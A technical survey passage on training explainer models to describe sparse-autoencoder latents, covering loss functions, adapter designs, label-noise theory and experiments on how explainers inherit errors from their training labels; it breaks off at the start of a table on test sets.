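The effect of low sensitivity depends on which vectors the researchers pair with labels. If they pair activations with the labels of the latents that fire, a text about watermelons will have no label about watermelons when the watermelon latent doesn't fire, even if the model represents them well. Pairing decoder directions with labels avoids this gap. Neither approach helps with concepts for which the SAE has no latent, which in the synthetic experiment were mostly rare ones.

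Errors that depend on the random seed are the most likely to average out, but only if the training data comes from several SAEs trained with different seeds. Errors that most SAEs share would remain, so correcting them requires information from outside the SAEs, such as supervision that doesn't use latents.

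## How are labels turned into training targets?

To train an explainer, researchers put each labelled latent's decoder direction into a prompt and use the label as the target answer. Training never compares the label with the texts that activate the latent. Designs differ mainly in which of the explainer's parameters are trained, which affects how closely it can copy individual labels. Researchers can also give labels to another language model, which writes training examples from them.

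### One pair, one training step

Suppose the latent from the scoring example, which fires on bridges, tunnels and aqueducts, has the label "transport infrastructure". Pepper and colleagues use a prompt that asks what a placeholder token means and starts the answer, stopping at an opening quotation mark. Injection replaces the placeholder's embedding with the latent's decoder direction, often after a transformation *f* such as rescaling. The forward pass then continues as usual, and later tokens can use the injected vector through attention.

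Training minimises the cross-entropy of the label:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid \text{prompt},\, f(\mathbf{d}),\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big)$$

Here **d** is the decoder direction, *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>*T*</sub> are the tokens of the label, and θ stands for the parameters that training may change. The tokens of the prompt don't count towards the loss. With made-up probabilities, one step might look like this:

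| Token of the label | Probability before | −log *p* before | Probability after | −log *p* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "transport" | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| "infrastructure" | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| Closing quotation mark | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Average (the loss) | | 2.30 | | 2.09 |

Pepper and colleagues add the closing quotation mark to every label so that the model learns to stop there.

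The loss lowers the logit of every word other than the one in the label, including words that would describe the latent better. For a single token, the derivative of −log *p* with respect to a word's logit is *p* − 1 for the word in the label and *p* for any other word. If the label's first word is "transport", with a probability of 0.02, and "bridges" has a probability of 0.30, the derivatives are −0.98 for "transport" and 0.30 for "bridges". A training step therefore raises the logit of "transport" and lowers that of "bridges", although "bridges" is closer to what the latent responds to. It would lower the logit of a perfect synonym of the label in the same way.

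At the second token, the explainer receives "transport" from the label, even if it would have written "bridges" itself. The explainer never writes a complete description of its own during training, so no such description is tested.

Over many pairs, the loss is lowest when the explainer's probabilities match how often each label occurs among similar vectors. If 70 of 100 nearly identical latents have labels beginning with "transport" and 30 have labels beginning with "bridges", the best probabilities for the first word are 0.7 and 0.3, which give an average loss of 0.61 on that word. The explainer can get below 0.61 only by memorising which latent has which label.

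Three groups have applied this loss to different sets of parameters:

| | Li and colleagues | Pepper and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to explain | Llama 3.1 8B | Mainly Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Gemma 3 1B, 4B and 27B, instruction-tuned |
| Where the vector goes in | At the input, in place of an embedding | At the input, in place of an embedding | At the SAE's own layer, added to four tokens |
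| What training changes | All parameters, or a small low-rank update | Only the adapter in front of the model | The layers after the injection |
| Labels | Neuronpedia, about 4 million | Goodfire, 45,418 (8B) and 61,521 (70B) | Neuronpedia, 12,000 to 48,000 after filtering |

### Fine-tuning the whole explainer

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li and colleagues fine-tune all the parameters of a copy of the model they want to explain. They train this copy, the explainer, to describe what kind of input activates an injected direction at a given layer. They also train explainers to predict the effects of swapping an activation or deleting part of a prompt. The answers for those two tasks come from running the model, so only the description task depends on labels.

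The vectors are decoder directions from the wider Llama Scope SAEs, which have about 131,000 latents per layer. Li and colleagues hold out 50 latents in each of 31 layers for testing. They report that 1,024 latents per layer make up 0.8% of the training data, which implies about 128,000 per layer in the full set, or 4 million in total. An explainer trained on only this 0.8%, about 32,000 pairs, reached 71% of the final score on held-out latents.

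They measured that score with GPT-4.1 mini, which rated the similarity between each description and Neuronpedia's label from 0 to 1. They also scored the descriptions by simulation:

| Method | Similarity to the label | Simulation, latents | Simulation, full activations | Simulation, differences between activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
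| Label of the most similar training latent | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five scales | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

The third row, which copies the label of the most similar training latent, is a useful check because it requires no explainer. It scores 0.59, probably in part because many latents have near-copies in the training set. The explainer's gain over this baseline, from 0.59 to 0.76, is better evidence of generalisation than its gain over the untrained model. Neither measure is independent of the labels. The first compares descriptions with them directly, and the second uses a simulation model that Li and colleagues also trained on Neuronpedia's SAE labels.

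The last two columns cover kinds of vectors that the explainers never saw in training. Full activations mix many concepts, and the differences come from pairs of prompts that state different facts. Qwen3 8B does nearly as well as Llama on held-out latents but scores below even the untrained Llama on full activations. Qwen's activations have a different number of dimensions, so its training includes a linear map from Llama's space into its own. The map seems to work for decoder directions but not for other vectors. Llama 3.1 70B had the same problem, with a simulation score of 0.13 on full activations. When Li and colleagues first trained its map to match ordinary activations, without any labels, the score rose to 0.34. A large set of labels therefore doesn't guarantee that an explainer will work on other kinds of vectors, and similarity between the explainer and the target model seems to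 matter a good deal.

A fully fine-tuned explainer can learn almost any relation between vectors and labels. Its billions of adjustable parameters can store even an unusual label for a single latent. It can also learn patterns that apply to only one region of the activation space, such as producing "technical terms" for anything near programming code. It has no access to the activating texts, so the labels of similar latents are its only evidence that a label is wrong.

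LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weights instead of the weights themselves, gave the same similarity score as full fine-tuning, 0.76. This task therefore doesn't seem to need most of the flexibility of full fine-tuning.

### Leaving the model frozen

Pepper and colleagues leave every weight of the model alone and train only an adapter, which transforms the vector before injection. Their simplest version is

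$$f(\mathbf{h}) = \alpha\,\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$$

where α is a single number and **b** is a vector of the same length *d* as **h**. The adapter has *d* + 1 parameters, or 4,097 for Llama 3.1 8B. Pepper and colleagues first scale every decoder direction to length 1, so that α sets the same injection strength for all latents.

They compared adapters on Llama Scope latents from layer 19, using Neuronpedia's labels. The last column converts the loss on held-out labels into a geometric mean:

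| Adapter | Trained parameters | Loss on held-out labels | Mean probability per label token |
|---|---|---|---|
| **h** (no adapter) | 0 | 4.83 | 0.8% |
| α**h** | 1 | 4.54 | 1.1% |
| α**h** + **b** | 4,097 | 1.79 | 17% |
| α**h** + *UV*<sup>T</sup>**h** + **b**, rank 64 | 528,000 | 1.62 | 20% |
| *W***h** + **b** | 16.8 million | 1.74 | 17% |

Adding the vector **b**, which is the same for every latent, accounts for most of the fall in the loss. That part of the fall must therefore come from what the labels have in common, such as their phrasing and usual subjects.

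The simple adapter has almost no room for individual labels. For any two latents,

$$f(\mathbf{h}_1) - f(\mathbf{h}_2) = \alpha\,(\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_2)$$

so the adapter can stretch and shift the whole set of vectors but cannot move one of them relative to the others. If one latent for bridges has the label "kitchen utensils", the adapter cannot learn that exception. Scattered errors of this kind should therefore have little effect on its descriptions.

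Pepper and colleagues argue that such an adapter "cannot learn input-dependent patterns". The adapter does apply the same transformation to every input, but the effect on the descriptions may still depend on the input, because **b** passes through the whole frozen model and can act like an extra instruction in the prompt. For example, an instruction to name the general category would turn "suspension bridges" into "infrastructure" and "espresso" into "beverages". The adapter can therefore learn a systematic error even though the resulting answers differ between latents.

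The full matrix *W* overfits instead. Its loss on the training labels fell to 0.64, a mean probability of 53% per token, but it did worse than the rank-64 adapter on new labels. Pepper and colleagues attribute this to the decoder directions, which spread over nearly all 4,096 dimensions and let a large matrix work almost like a lookup table. Adding five paraphrases of each label to the training data did not prevent it. On a different dataset, the full matrix did best. That dataset pairs vectors from prompts such as "Tell me about bananas" with several descriptions of each topic. Over 90% of the variance in those vectors lies in about 200 dimensions, which leaves much less room for memorisation.

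A lower loss doesn't always mean better descriptions. Pepper and colleagues trained two adapters on Llama Scope latents, one of them with the low-rank term *UV*<sup>T</sup>**h**, and tested both on held-out latents from two SAEs:

| Adapter | Detection F1, Llama Scope | Hit rate, Llama Scope | Hit rate, Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| α**h** + **b** | 0.706 | 46.1% | 52.1% |
| With the low-rank term | 0.722 | 44.6% | 42.1% |

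The low-rank term lowers the loss and slightly raises the detection score, but it lowers the hit rate on Goodfire's latents by ten points. The extra parameters apparently fit something specific to Llama Scope or its labels. For Goodfire's 70B SAE, the low-rank term raised the hit rate from 66.8% to 69.7%, but in that case the training and test latents came from the same SAE.

The choice of labels also mattered. A simple adapter trained on Goodfire's labels had a slightly higher hit rate on Llama Scope latents (47.6%) than the one trained on Llama Scope's own labels. Pepper and colleagues suggest that Goodfire's labels may be better, or better suited to an instruction-tuned model. But the Goodfire-trained adapter had a lower detection score (0.677), so the two sets of labels may just train adapters to write descriptions of different breadth.

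The frozen design performs only slightly worse than fine-tuning. On Goodfire's 8B latents, the simple adapter reached a hit rate of 59.2%, compared with 62.3% for a LoRA explainer. Adding more labels helps the adapter less after 20,000 to 30,000 pairs. The adapter also works without information about which layer a vector comes from. One adapter trained on 32 layers together slightly outperformed 32 separate ones, with hit rates of 65.7% and 64.7% on an easier version of the test. This could mean that directions keep their meaning across layers, or that **b** mainly provides general guidance on how to write a label.

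### Training only the later layers

Meng and colleagues inject the decoder direction at the layer where the SAE was trained, and fine-tune only the parts of the model that come after it. Their prompt announces an intervention in the model's hidden states and ends with an unfinished sentence about the target concept. At each of the last four tokens of the formatted prompt, they compute

$$\mathbf{h}'_s = \mathbf{h}_s + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}$$

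where **h**<sub>*s*</sub> is the activation at token *s* and *n̄* is the average length of the four activations. With their default α of 0.2, the injected vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation. The prompt's own activations remain in place, whereas the other two designs replace an embedding.

The early layers stay frozen because they produce the activation space in which the decoder directions are meaningful. If training changed those layers, the directions might no longer match the activations.

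Meng and colleagues train on labels that pass a quality filter. They measure the result by reference agreement, the share of outputs that a judge finds to match the existing label. For layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, they tested 1,000 latents whose labels had also passed the filter:

| Training pairs | Reference agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% |

The first 1,500 pairs produce about two thirds of the final score. They can cover only a small part of what the test latents respond to, so they probably teach the model mostly how to answer using information it already has about its own activations. Later pairs raise the score less, and may supply finer distinctions and more examples of how the labelling model writes.

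Agreement seems to depend on the layer where the vector is injected. With 12,000 pairs, it was 48% at layer 16, about 40% at layers 31 and 40, and 25% at layer 53. This may be because later injection leaves fewer layers to turn the vector into words. But the cause is uncertain, because each layer also has a different SAE and a different test set, and Meng and colleagues trained each explainer only once. The smaller models did worse, and the 1B model never got above 20% on this kind of test set.

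Training also makes the explainer much less sensitive to injection strength. That sensitivity was a serious problem for untrained self-explanation. Agreement stayed between 51% and 54% for every tested value of α from 0.1 to 1, and fell to 19% only at 0.01. Each explainer was tested at the strength it was trained on, so the result doesn't show that one explainer works at every strength.

Freezing the early layers does little to stop the explainer from learning the mistakes in its labels. At layer 16 of the 27B model, about three quarters of the layers remain trainable, as does the output layer that determines the words, and together they have ample capacity to memorise labels. Going through the training data only once is a stronger restraint, because it gives the explainer little opportunity to memorise a single odd label. The explainer can still learn a pattern shared by thousands of labels,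 since that pattern appears thousands of times in one pass.

The explainer can combine directions in ways that no training pair demonstrated. When Meng and colleagues injected two directions together, one described as "love and enthusiasm" and the other as "coffee and its contexts", the explainer wrote "love of coffee". They chose which examples to show, but a lookup table of labels could not have produced this answer.

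An explainer can also apply what it learns from one SAE's labels to other SAEs and even other models. The 27B explainer, trained on an SAE with about 262,000 latents, reached 64% agreement on a smaller SAE at the same layer without further training. Meng and colleagues then fitted a linear map from the 1B model's activations to the 27B model's, using ordinary text and no labels. With this map, the 27B explainer described the 1B model's latents about as well as an explainer trained for that model (18.2% against 17.6%). It did somewhat worse than the 4B model's own explainer on that model's latents (32.8% against 37.6%). A systematic error in the labels for one model could therefore also appear in descriptions of another model's latents.

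### Labels as definitions of concepts

A label can also influence training data without being paired with the latent's vector. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compare methods for detecting concepts in a model's activations and for steering, which means changing the activations so that the output expresses a chosen concept. To get a list of concepts, they sampled 500 of Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope SAEs at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B.

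For each label, GPT-4o mini writes 72 responses to ordinary instructions that incorporate the concept. Another 72 responses, without the concept, come from the Gemma model itself. The test set also has harder negative examples, which use a related word in a different sense. One of the simplest methods in the comparison takes the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of text:

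$$\mathbf{w} = \operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{h}\mid\text{concept present}) - \operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{h}\mid\text{concept absent})$$

The resulting vector can detect the concept or, when added to the activations, steer towards it.

The label therefore defines the correct answer. One latent from the error audit fires on phrases such as "rather than" but has a label about algorithmic processes. If AxBench used that label, GPT-4o mini would write about algorithms, and the difference of means would learn to detect algorithms and score well. The SAE latent would still fire on "rather than" and would score badly, even though only its label is wrong. A wrong label thus lowers the SAE's score heavily but has little effect on methods trained on the generated texts.

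If a label is so vague that it fits almost any sentence, the two sets of texts barely differ in content, but GPT-4o mini wrote one and Gemma wrote the other. A method could then tell them apart by style and appear to have learned a concept. Only the harder negatives make this less likely, because GPT-4o mini writes them too.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels lean towards single tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that the SAEs' poor results partly reflect this. They tested one remedy, which was to ignore the label's own latent and pick the latent that best separated the training texts. These are the averages over the four layers:

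| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent to which the label belongs | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen on the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |

Choosing a different latent closes about 90% of the gap in detection between the SAE and the difference of means. Wrong labels and low sensitivity are both likely reasons. The score for word counts also shows that the concept can usually be identified from the vocabulary of the generated texts, which favors latents that respond to particular words.

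The same remedy did not help with steering, where a judge rates how well the output expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that doesn't express the concept gets zero. If half of the labels were wrong about their latents' effects and all of those latents scored zero, the others would have to average 0.33, which is above the difference of means but far below prompting. Label errors could change the SAEs' rank among steering vectors, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between SAEs and prompting. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* (2026), a reply that uses AxBench's ratings with data from several Stack Exchange forums, also disputes AxBench's conclusion about SAEs.

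Wu and colleagues also generated data for about 16,000 Gemma Scope labels and released the vectors they trained on it. Each vector and its label could serve as a training pair for an explainer. A label that misdescribed its original latent may well describe its new vector accurately, because the text used to train the vector was written to fit the label. The labels would still determine which concepts the explainer is trained on and how broadly it describes them.

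## Which labelling errors does a trained explainer inherit?

An explainer inherits an error if the wrong label is the most common one among vectors that the explainer treats as similar, or if it memorises that label individually. Both claims follow from the training loss, and experiments with other kinds of model support them. Direct evidence from SAE labels is more limited, and most of it comes from three experiments by Pepper and colleagues.

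### Why the commonest label wins

Take a group of vectors so alike that the explainer gives them all the same probabilities. Let *q*(*y*) be the share of the group that has the label *y*, and *p*(*y*) the probability that the explainer gives to *y*. The average cross-entropy over the group is

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y) \;=\; -\sum_y q(y)\log q(y) \;+\; \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The first sum on the right depends only on the labels, so training can't change it. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Training therefore pushes the explainer towards these proportions, whether or not the labels are true. Many explainers, including the one from Meng and colleagues, then write by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. A small lead in the proportions can then decide the whole description.

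As an invented example, suppose that 100 latents have nearly identical decoder directions and all respond to bridges. Forty have the correct label, "bridges". In one version, the other 60 have 30 different wrong labels, each on two latents. In the other version, all 60 have the same vague label, "terms related to infrastructure". The table treats each label as a single answer.

| | 30 different wrong labels | One shared vague label |
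|---|---|---|
| Correct training labels | 40% | 40% |
| Lowest possible average loss without memorising | 2.71 | 0.67 |
| Correct outputs with greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
| Correct outputs when sampling at temperature 0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| Correct outputs when sampling at temperature 1 | 40% | 40% |

With greedy decoding, the explainer is right about every latent in the first version and wrong about every latent in the second, although the two sets of labels are equally accurate. Sampling at temperature 1 removes this difference because it reproduces the proportions in the training data. The loss is much lower in the second version because a repeated error is easy to predict, so choosing the labels with the lower loss would produce the explainer that gives wrong explanations under greedy decoding.

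A wrong label can be the most common one even when most labels are correct, because the correct labels may be worded differently. Suppose the 40 correct labels use 20 different wordings, such as "bridges", "names of bridges" and "structures that cross water", with two latents each. A vague label shared by only ten latents would then be the most common. Specific labels can vary in wording more easily than vague ones, which often recur word for word.

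Explainers also write one token at a time, so wrong labels with different content can still determine how the explainer's label begins if they share an opening. If all 30 wrong labels start with "references to", that opening has a probability of 0.6 and greedy decoding selects it. Each of the wrong endings then has a probability of only 3%. The explainer may still write "references to bridges" if it has learned from other latents to name the latent's content after this opening, in which case it inherits the phrasing but not the errors.

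A repeated label does harm only if the latents that share it also have similar directions. In the Goodfire labels that Pepper and colleagues used, 51 latents share the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet". One of them was a held-out latent that responds to event handlers, code that runs when something happens, such as a mouse click. The adapter described this latent correctly. The training latents closest to it probably had more specific labels. Pepper and colleagues didn't check this, and they chose the case because it was striking.

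### Tests on other kinds of model

Researchers have extensively tested whether scattered label errors average out. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled image, they added 100 with random labels. On average, 11 of every 101 labels were then correct, while each of the nine wrong digits received 10. The best network still classified more than 90% of the test images correctly.

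They then made the noise less uniform, using 20 noisy labels for each clean one and favouring particular wrong digits. Accuracy stayed close to the level for uniform noise until the most common wrong digit was almost as frequent as the right one, which is where the derivation puts the limit. The experiment stopped when the two were equally frequent, so it didn't test what happens when a wrong label is more frequent than the right one.

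For uniform noise, the limit has a simple formula. If there are *K* possible labels and a label is wrong with probability η, each particular wrong label has a probability of η/(*K* − 1). The right label is the commonest if

$$1-\eta > \frac{\eta}{K-1} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \eta < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that below this threshold, certain deep networks approach the best possible accuracy as the training data grows. With the 31 labels of the bridge example, the threshold is 97%, so a 60% rate of scattered errors is well below it. The proof assumes that every wrong label is equally likely, which isn't true of systematic errors.

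These results are also too encouraging for SAE labels because averaging out errors requires many examples of the same thing. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Each digit has thousands of training images, but a latent for a rare concept may have only a few close neighbours. If three of five neighbours have wrong labels and two of those labels happen to agree, they tie with the two correct ones.

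OpenAI researchers compared scattered and systematic errors in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where a "student" model learns from the answers of a weaker "teacher". One experiment uses linear classifiers on the activations of a language model that has read science questions. The teacher receives only some of the numbers in each activation vector, and the student receives all of them, so the student can reproduce any mistake the teacher makes. The researchers compared three sets of labels:

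- **The teacher's own answers.** The student was hardly better than the teacher. It agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, so it had learned many of the mistakes.
- **Correct answers with random flips.** The researchers flipped enough answers to match the teacher's accuracy. The student became substantially more accurate than its labels.
- **The teacher's answers with random flips added.** The student came close to the accuracy that the teacher had before the flips.

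Of the available results, the third most closely matches a real set of SAE labels, which contains both kinds of error. Training removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones. But these tasks have only two possible answers, so they can't show what happens to errors in a label's breadth or wording.

The same researchers also added a sentence with the teacher's answer to every prompt, which made the answer trivial to copy. The student then recovered an average of only 0.2% of the gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct answers, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

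### When a vector predicts its own mislabelling

Errors in SAE labels are systematic rather than random, because a labelling model that receives the same examples and settings will usually write much the same label again, mistakes included. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) study the case where the teacher's errors are a fixed function of the input. They show that a student can correct a mistake if it can't copy the mistake without making others. Suppose an explainer has to treat ten similar latents alike. If only one of them has a wrong label, copying it would make the explainer mismatch the labels of the other nine, whereas it can copy a wrong label shared by all ten without any mismatch.

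Whether an error is scattered or systematic therefore depends on the explainer. Lang and colleagues describe a teacher that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly and learn nothing else. A student that uses sentence embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together, does better than the rule. An explainer is more like the second student because it receives directions from a model's activation space, but it can still learn any error that follows the geometry of that space.

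Errors in published labels differ in whether someone could predict them from the vector alone. He and colleagues describe a vague label on a latent for the Dart programming language. That error is probably predictable, because latents for code tend to have related directions and may well have similar labels. The label "coffee" on a latent that also fires on "coffins" would not be predictable if it depended on which examples the labelling model happened to receive, because the decoder direction contains no information about that choice.

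An explainer should inherit the confident tone of labels for latents without a coherent pattern, but not their varied content. Omissions are the most predictable errors. If no label mentions a latent's effect on the output, the explainer has no examples to learn this from. The explainer may or may not inherit GPT-5's error of labelling the word "Hates" as a class of verbs. The error would be systematic if GPT-5 did the same for other verb forms, but one case can't settle that.

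For their guarantees, Lang and colleagues assume that the teacher is wrong on less than half of the examples in each class. Meng and colleagues audited an unfiltered collection in which 88.5% of latents lacked either a clear pattern or an accurate label. This is well outside the assumption, though an explainer might still average out the errors if they are varied enough, as in the bridge example.

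Adding training examples doesn't help if they repeat the same error. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about activations, and tried SAE labels as extra training data. They kept about 45,000 labels with detection scores above 80% and wrote four yes-or-no questions from each. For a latent labelled as responding to sports stadiums, the four questions might ask whether it is related to sports, to stadiums, to libraries and to hospitals. If the latent actually responds to crowds, all four answers still follow the label, so one mistake shapes four training examples that agree with each other. The resulting model became much better at describing latents but did not surpass the GPT-5 mini baseline. A limit inherited from the labels could explain this result, but so could too little training, and Karvonen and colleagues call these experiments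 preliminary.

### Memorising labels one by one

The derivation assumes that the explainer can't tell similar latents apart, but an explainer with enough capacity can memorise each latent's label. In the bridge example, an explainer that had memorised all 100 labels would label 40 of the latents correctly, whether the errors were scattered or systematic. Averaging would get all 100 right with scattered errors and none right with systematic ones, so memorisation would make the explainer less accurate in the first case and more accurate in the second.

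The full-matrix adapter that Pepper and colleagues trained on Llama Scope labels had a loss of 0.64 on those labels and 1.743 on unseen ones. On average, it gave each token of a training label about three times the probability it gave a token of an unseen label. This gap reflects what the adapter stored about individual labels. Storing a wrong label lowers the training loss as much as storing a right one, so the adapter must have stored errors too, although Pepper and colleagues didn't examine its answers for mislabelled training latents.

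The amount of memorisation depends on the number of labels as well as the size of the adapter. The table gives the loss on new labels for three collections, with the best result for each in bold:

| Adapter | Gemma Scope, about 16,000 latents | Gemma Scope, about 131,000 latents | Llama Scope, about 164,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| α**h** + **b** | **1.960** | 2.008 | 1.787 |
| With a low-rank term, rank 64 | 2.075 | **1.879** | **1.619** |
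| Full matrix | 2.327 | 1.986 | 1.743 |

On the smallest collection, the simplest adapter did best, and each increase in the rank of the added term made the result worse. A full matrix has almost 800 parameters per latent in that collection, compared with about 100 in the two larger ones. Training an explainer on only a small set of carefully chosen labels could therefore increase memorisation unless its capacity is also reduced.

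Stopping training early doesn't fully prevent an explainer from learning label errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* found that students trained by a weak model often improved at first and only later learned its errors, which suggests stopping before they do. But after one pass through the Llama Scope labels, the full-matrix adapter already had a higher loss than the rank-64 adapter, 1.691 against 1.661. Pepper and colleagues also gave each Goodfire latent six wordings of its label, so a single pass showed the explainer every vector six times. The full-matrix adapter did best about a third of the way through the first pass, then got worse.

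Memorised errors matter most when researchers run an explainer on the latents it was trained on, for instance to relabel them, because it may return the old, wrong label. The explainer can also repeat these errors on new latents that are near-copies of a training latent.

### Labels in capital letters

To test what a simple adapter learns from a property shared by every label, Pepper and colleagues converted Goodfire's labels to capital letters and trained the adapter α**h** + **b** on them. They generated descriptions for 1,000 latents at six injection scales. A higher scale gives **h** more influence relative to **b**.

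| Scale | Descriptions in capitals | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 12.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

The capitals come from **b**, since they disappear as the vector gains influence. They did little harm to the content: when Pepper and colleagues chose the best of the six descriptions for each latent and tested it again, the hit rate was 60.7%, compared with 61.8% for an adapter trained on the original labels. The experiment shows that the adapter inherited the style of its labels, and the comparison is well controlled because only the letter case differed.

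At low scales, the descriptions have generic content as well as the inherited style. For the latent that responds to event handlers, the description at scale 0.5 was "THE ASSISTANT IS EXPLAINING HOW TO USE A NEW CONCEPT OR FEATURE", which could describe many conversations with an assistant. At 1.3 it was "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING", and at 5.5 it was about the prepositions "on" and "at".

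An explainer can easily inherit capital letters from its training labels because nothing in the vector conflicts with them. But if a latent's direction encodes bridges and its label mentions railways, the frozen model's own interpretation of the vector competes with what the adapter has learned. The result for capitals therefore doesn't measure how much false content an explainer would inherit.

Meng and colleagues warn that their explainer "may inherit errors" from its labels, but no published study appears to have tested this directly by planting known errors in SAE labels and retraining an explainer on them. Researchers could start with well-checked labels and replace a growing share of those in one region of the activation space, either with a single false label or with many different ones. If the derivation is right, descriptions of held-out latents should change abruptly when the single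 false label becomes more common than the correct one, and should change much less when the false labels vary.

### Descriptions of a zero vector

With a vector of zeros, the output of the adapter α**h** + **b** is just **b**. Any description it produces must come from **b**, the prompt and the frozen model. Pepper and colleagues tried this with adapters trained on different data:

| Model | Training data | Most probable description |
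|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope labels | "references to specific locations and their characteristics" |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Goodfire labels | "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives" |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wikipedia topics | The Russian composer of *Eugene Onegin* |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wikipedia topics | A British psychedelic rock band of the 1960s |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Wikipedia topics | The Ebola outbreak of 1976 in Zaire |

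The first two adapters use the same frozen model, so the difference between their answers comes from training. Each has learned the typical phrasing of its label collection. This also showed in random samples, where many of the Goodfire adapter's began with "The assistant is" and the Llama Scope adapter produced phrases such as "numerical values and measurements". Both adapters have also inherited some content, namely the broad categories that their labels often describe.

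This explanation doesn't fully account for the topic-trained adapters. All three learned from the same collection of topics, but one defaulted to Russian culture, another to popular music, and the third to science and history. The labels taught them to name something specific, but which subject they named must depend partly on the model or on chance in training.

A zero vector has no correct description, so none of these answers is an error in the usual sense. But the adapter can't indicate that there is nothing to describe. It would probably produce a similar description for a real vector it can't interpret, and a reader could easily mistake "references to specific locations" for a finding.

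### The unspoken step in a two-step question

The third experiment tests whether the adapters can describe ordinary activations, which none of them were trained on. Pepper and colleagues used prompts such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of". Llama 3.1 8B correctly continues with "Athens" without mentioning Plato. If the model identifies the author first, a good explainer should detect Plato somewhere in the model's activations.

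Pepper and colleagues selected 500 prompts for which the model knew the intermediate answer and gave the right final answer immediately. They generated ten descriptions of each activation, taken at every layer and 20 token positions, for a total of 6,400 descriptions per prompt. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one description named the intermediate person or thing.

| Adapter | Prompts with at least one success |
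|---|---|
| None | 56.4% |
| Trained on Llama Scope labels | 66.4% |
| Trained on Wikipedia topics | 91.0% |

These percentages make the task look easier than it is, because a prompt counts as a success if just one of 6,400 descriptions names the right entity. On prompts where both the topic-trained adapter and the untrained method succeeded, 4.26% of the adapter's descriptions named the right entity, compared with 0.38% of the untrained method's. On prompts where both the adapter trained on SAE labels and the untrained method succeeded, the figures were 0.71% and 0.43%.

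Pepper and colleagues read some of the SAE-trained adapter's failures and found that it often described the current token, even at later layers. For the activation at "city", for example, it might describe the word "city" instead of Plato. They point out that many SAE latents respond to particular tokens, so training on their labels teaches the adapter to name tokens, which training on the topic labels never does. The adapter has inherited content from the SAE labels, since they influenced which part of the activation it describes as well as how it words the description.

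The adapter's tendency to name tokens is not necessarily an inherited error. A label that names a token can be accurate for its latent, and the activation at "city" does contain information about that word. The adapter may have learned from correct labels to look for the wrong information. Fixing inaccurate labels would not remove this tendency, and replacing overly general labels with exact tokens might strengthen it.

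Each adapter also does best on the kind of vector it was trained on. On held-out topic vectors, the simple adapter trained on Llama Scope labels gave a description that matched the right topic best in only 8.7% of cases, compared with 79.4% for the one trained on topics. On Goodfire's latents, the Llama Scope adapter did better, with a hit rate of 52.1% compared with 47.0%. This suggests that the two adapters learned to describe different things, not simply that one set of labels is better.

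The comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels, because the training vectors differed too. One adapter learned from decoder directions with a single label each, and the other from activations with about 17 descriptions per topic. A cleaner experiment would train two adapters on the same vectors, one with labels that name tokens and the other with labels that name topics.

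## How can an explainer be tested when its answer key may be wrong?

An explainer that has inherited an error will match every test label that contains the same error. The usual test can't reveal this, because its labels come from the same collection as the training labels. Meng and colleagues test their explainer, SAEVerbalizer, this way, using a judge model to compare each output with the existing label, or *reference*. They warn that the resulting measure, reference agreement, doesn't establish whether a description is correct.

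### Agreement with filtered labels

Meng and colleagues set aside three test sets from the Neuronpedia labels that passed their filter. Two had to meet a stricter standard than the training labels, and one of those two contains only latents with low index numbers, which the SAE's training objective favours.

| Test set | Latents | Untrained model | SAEVerbalizer | Fourteen variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
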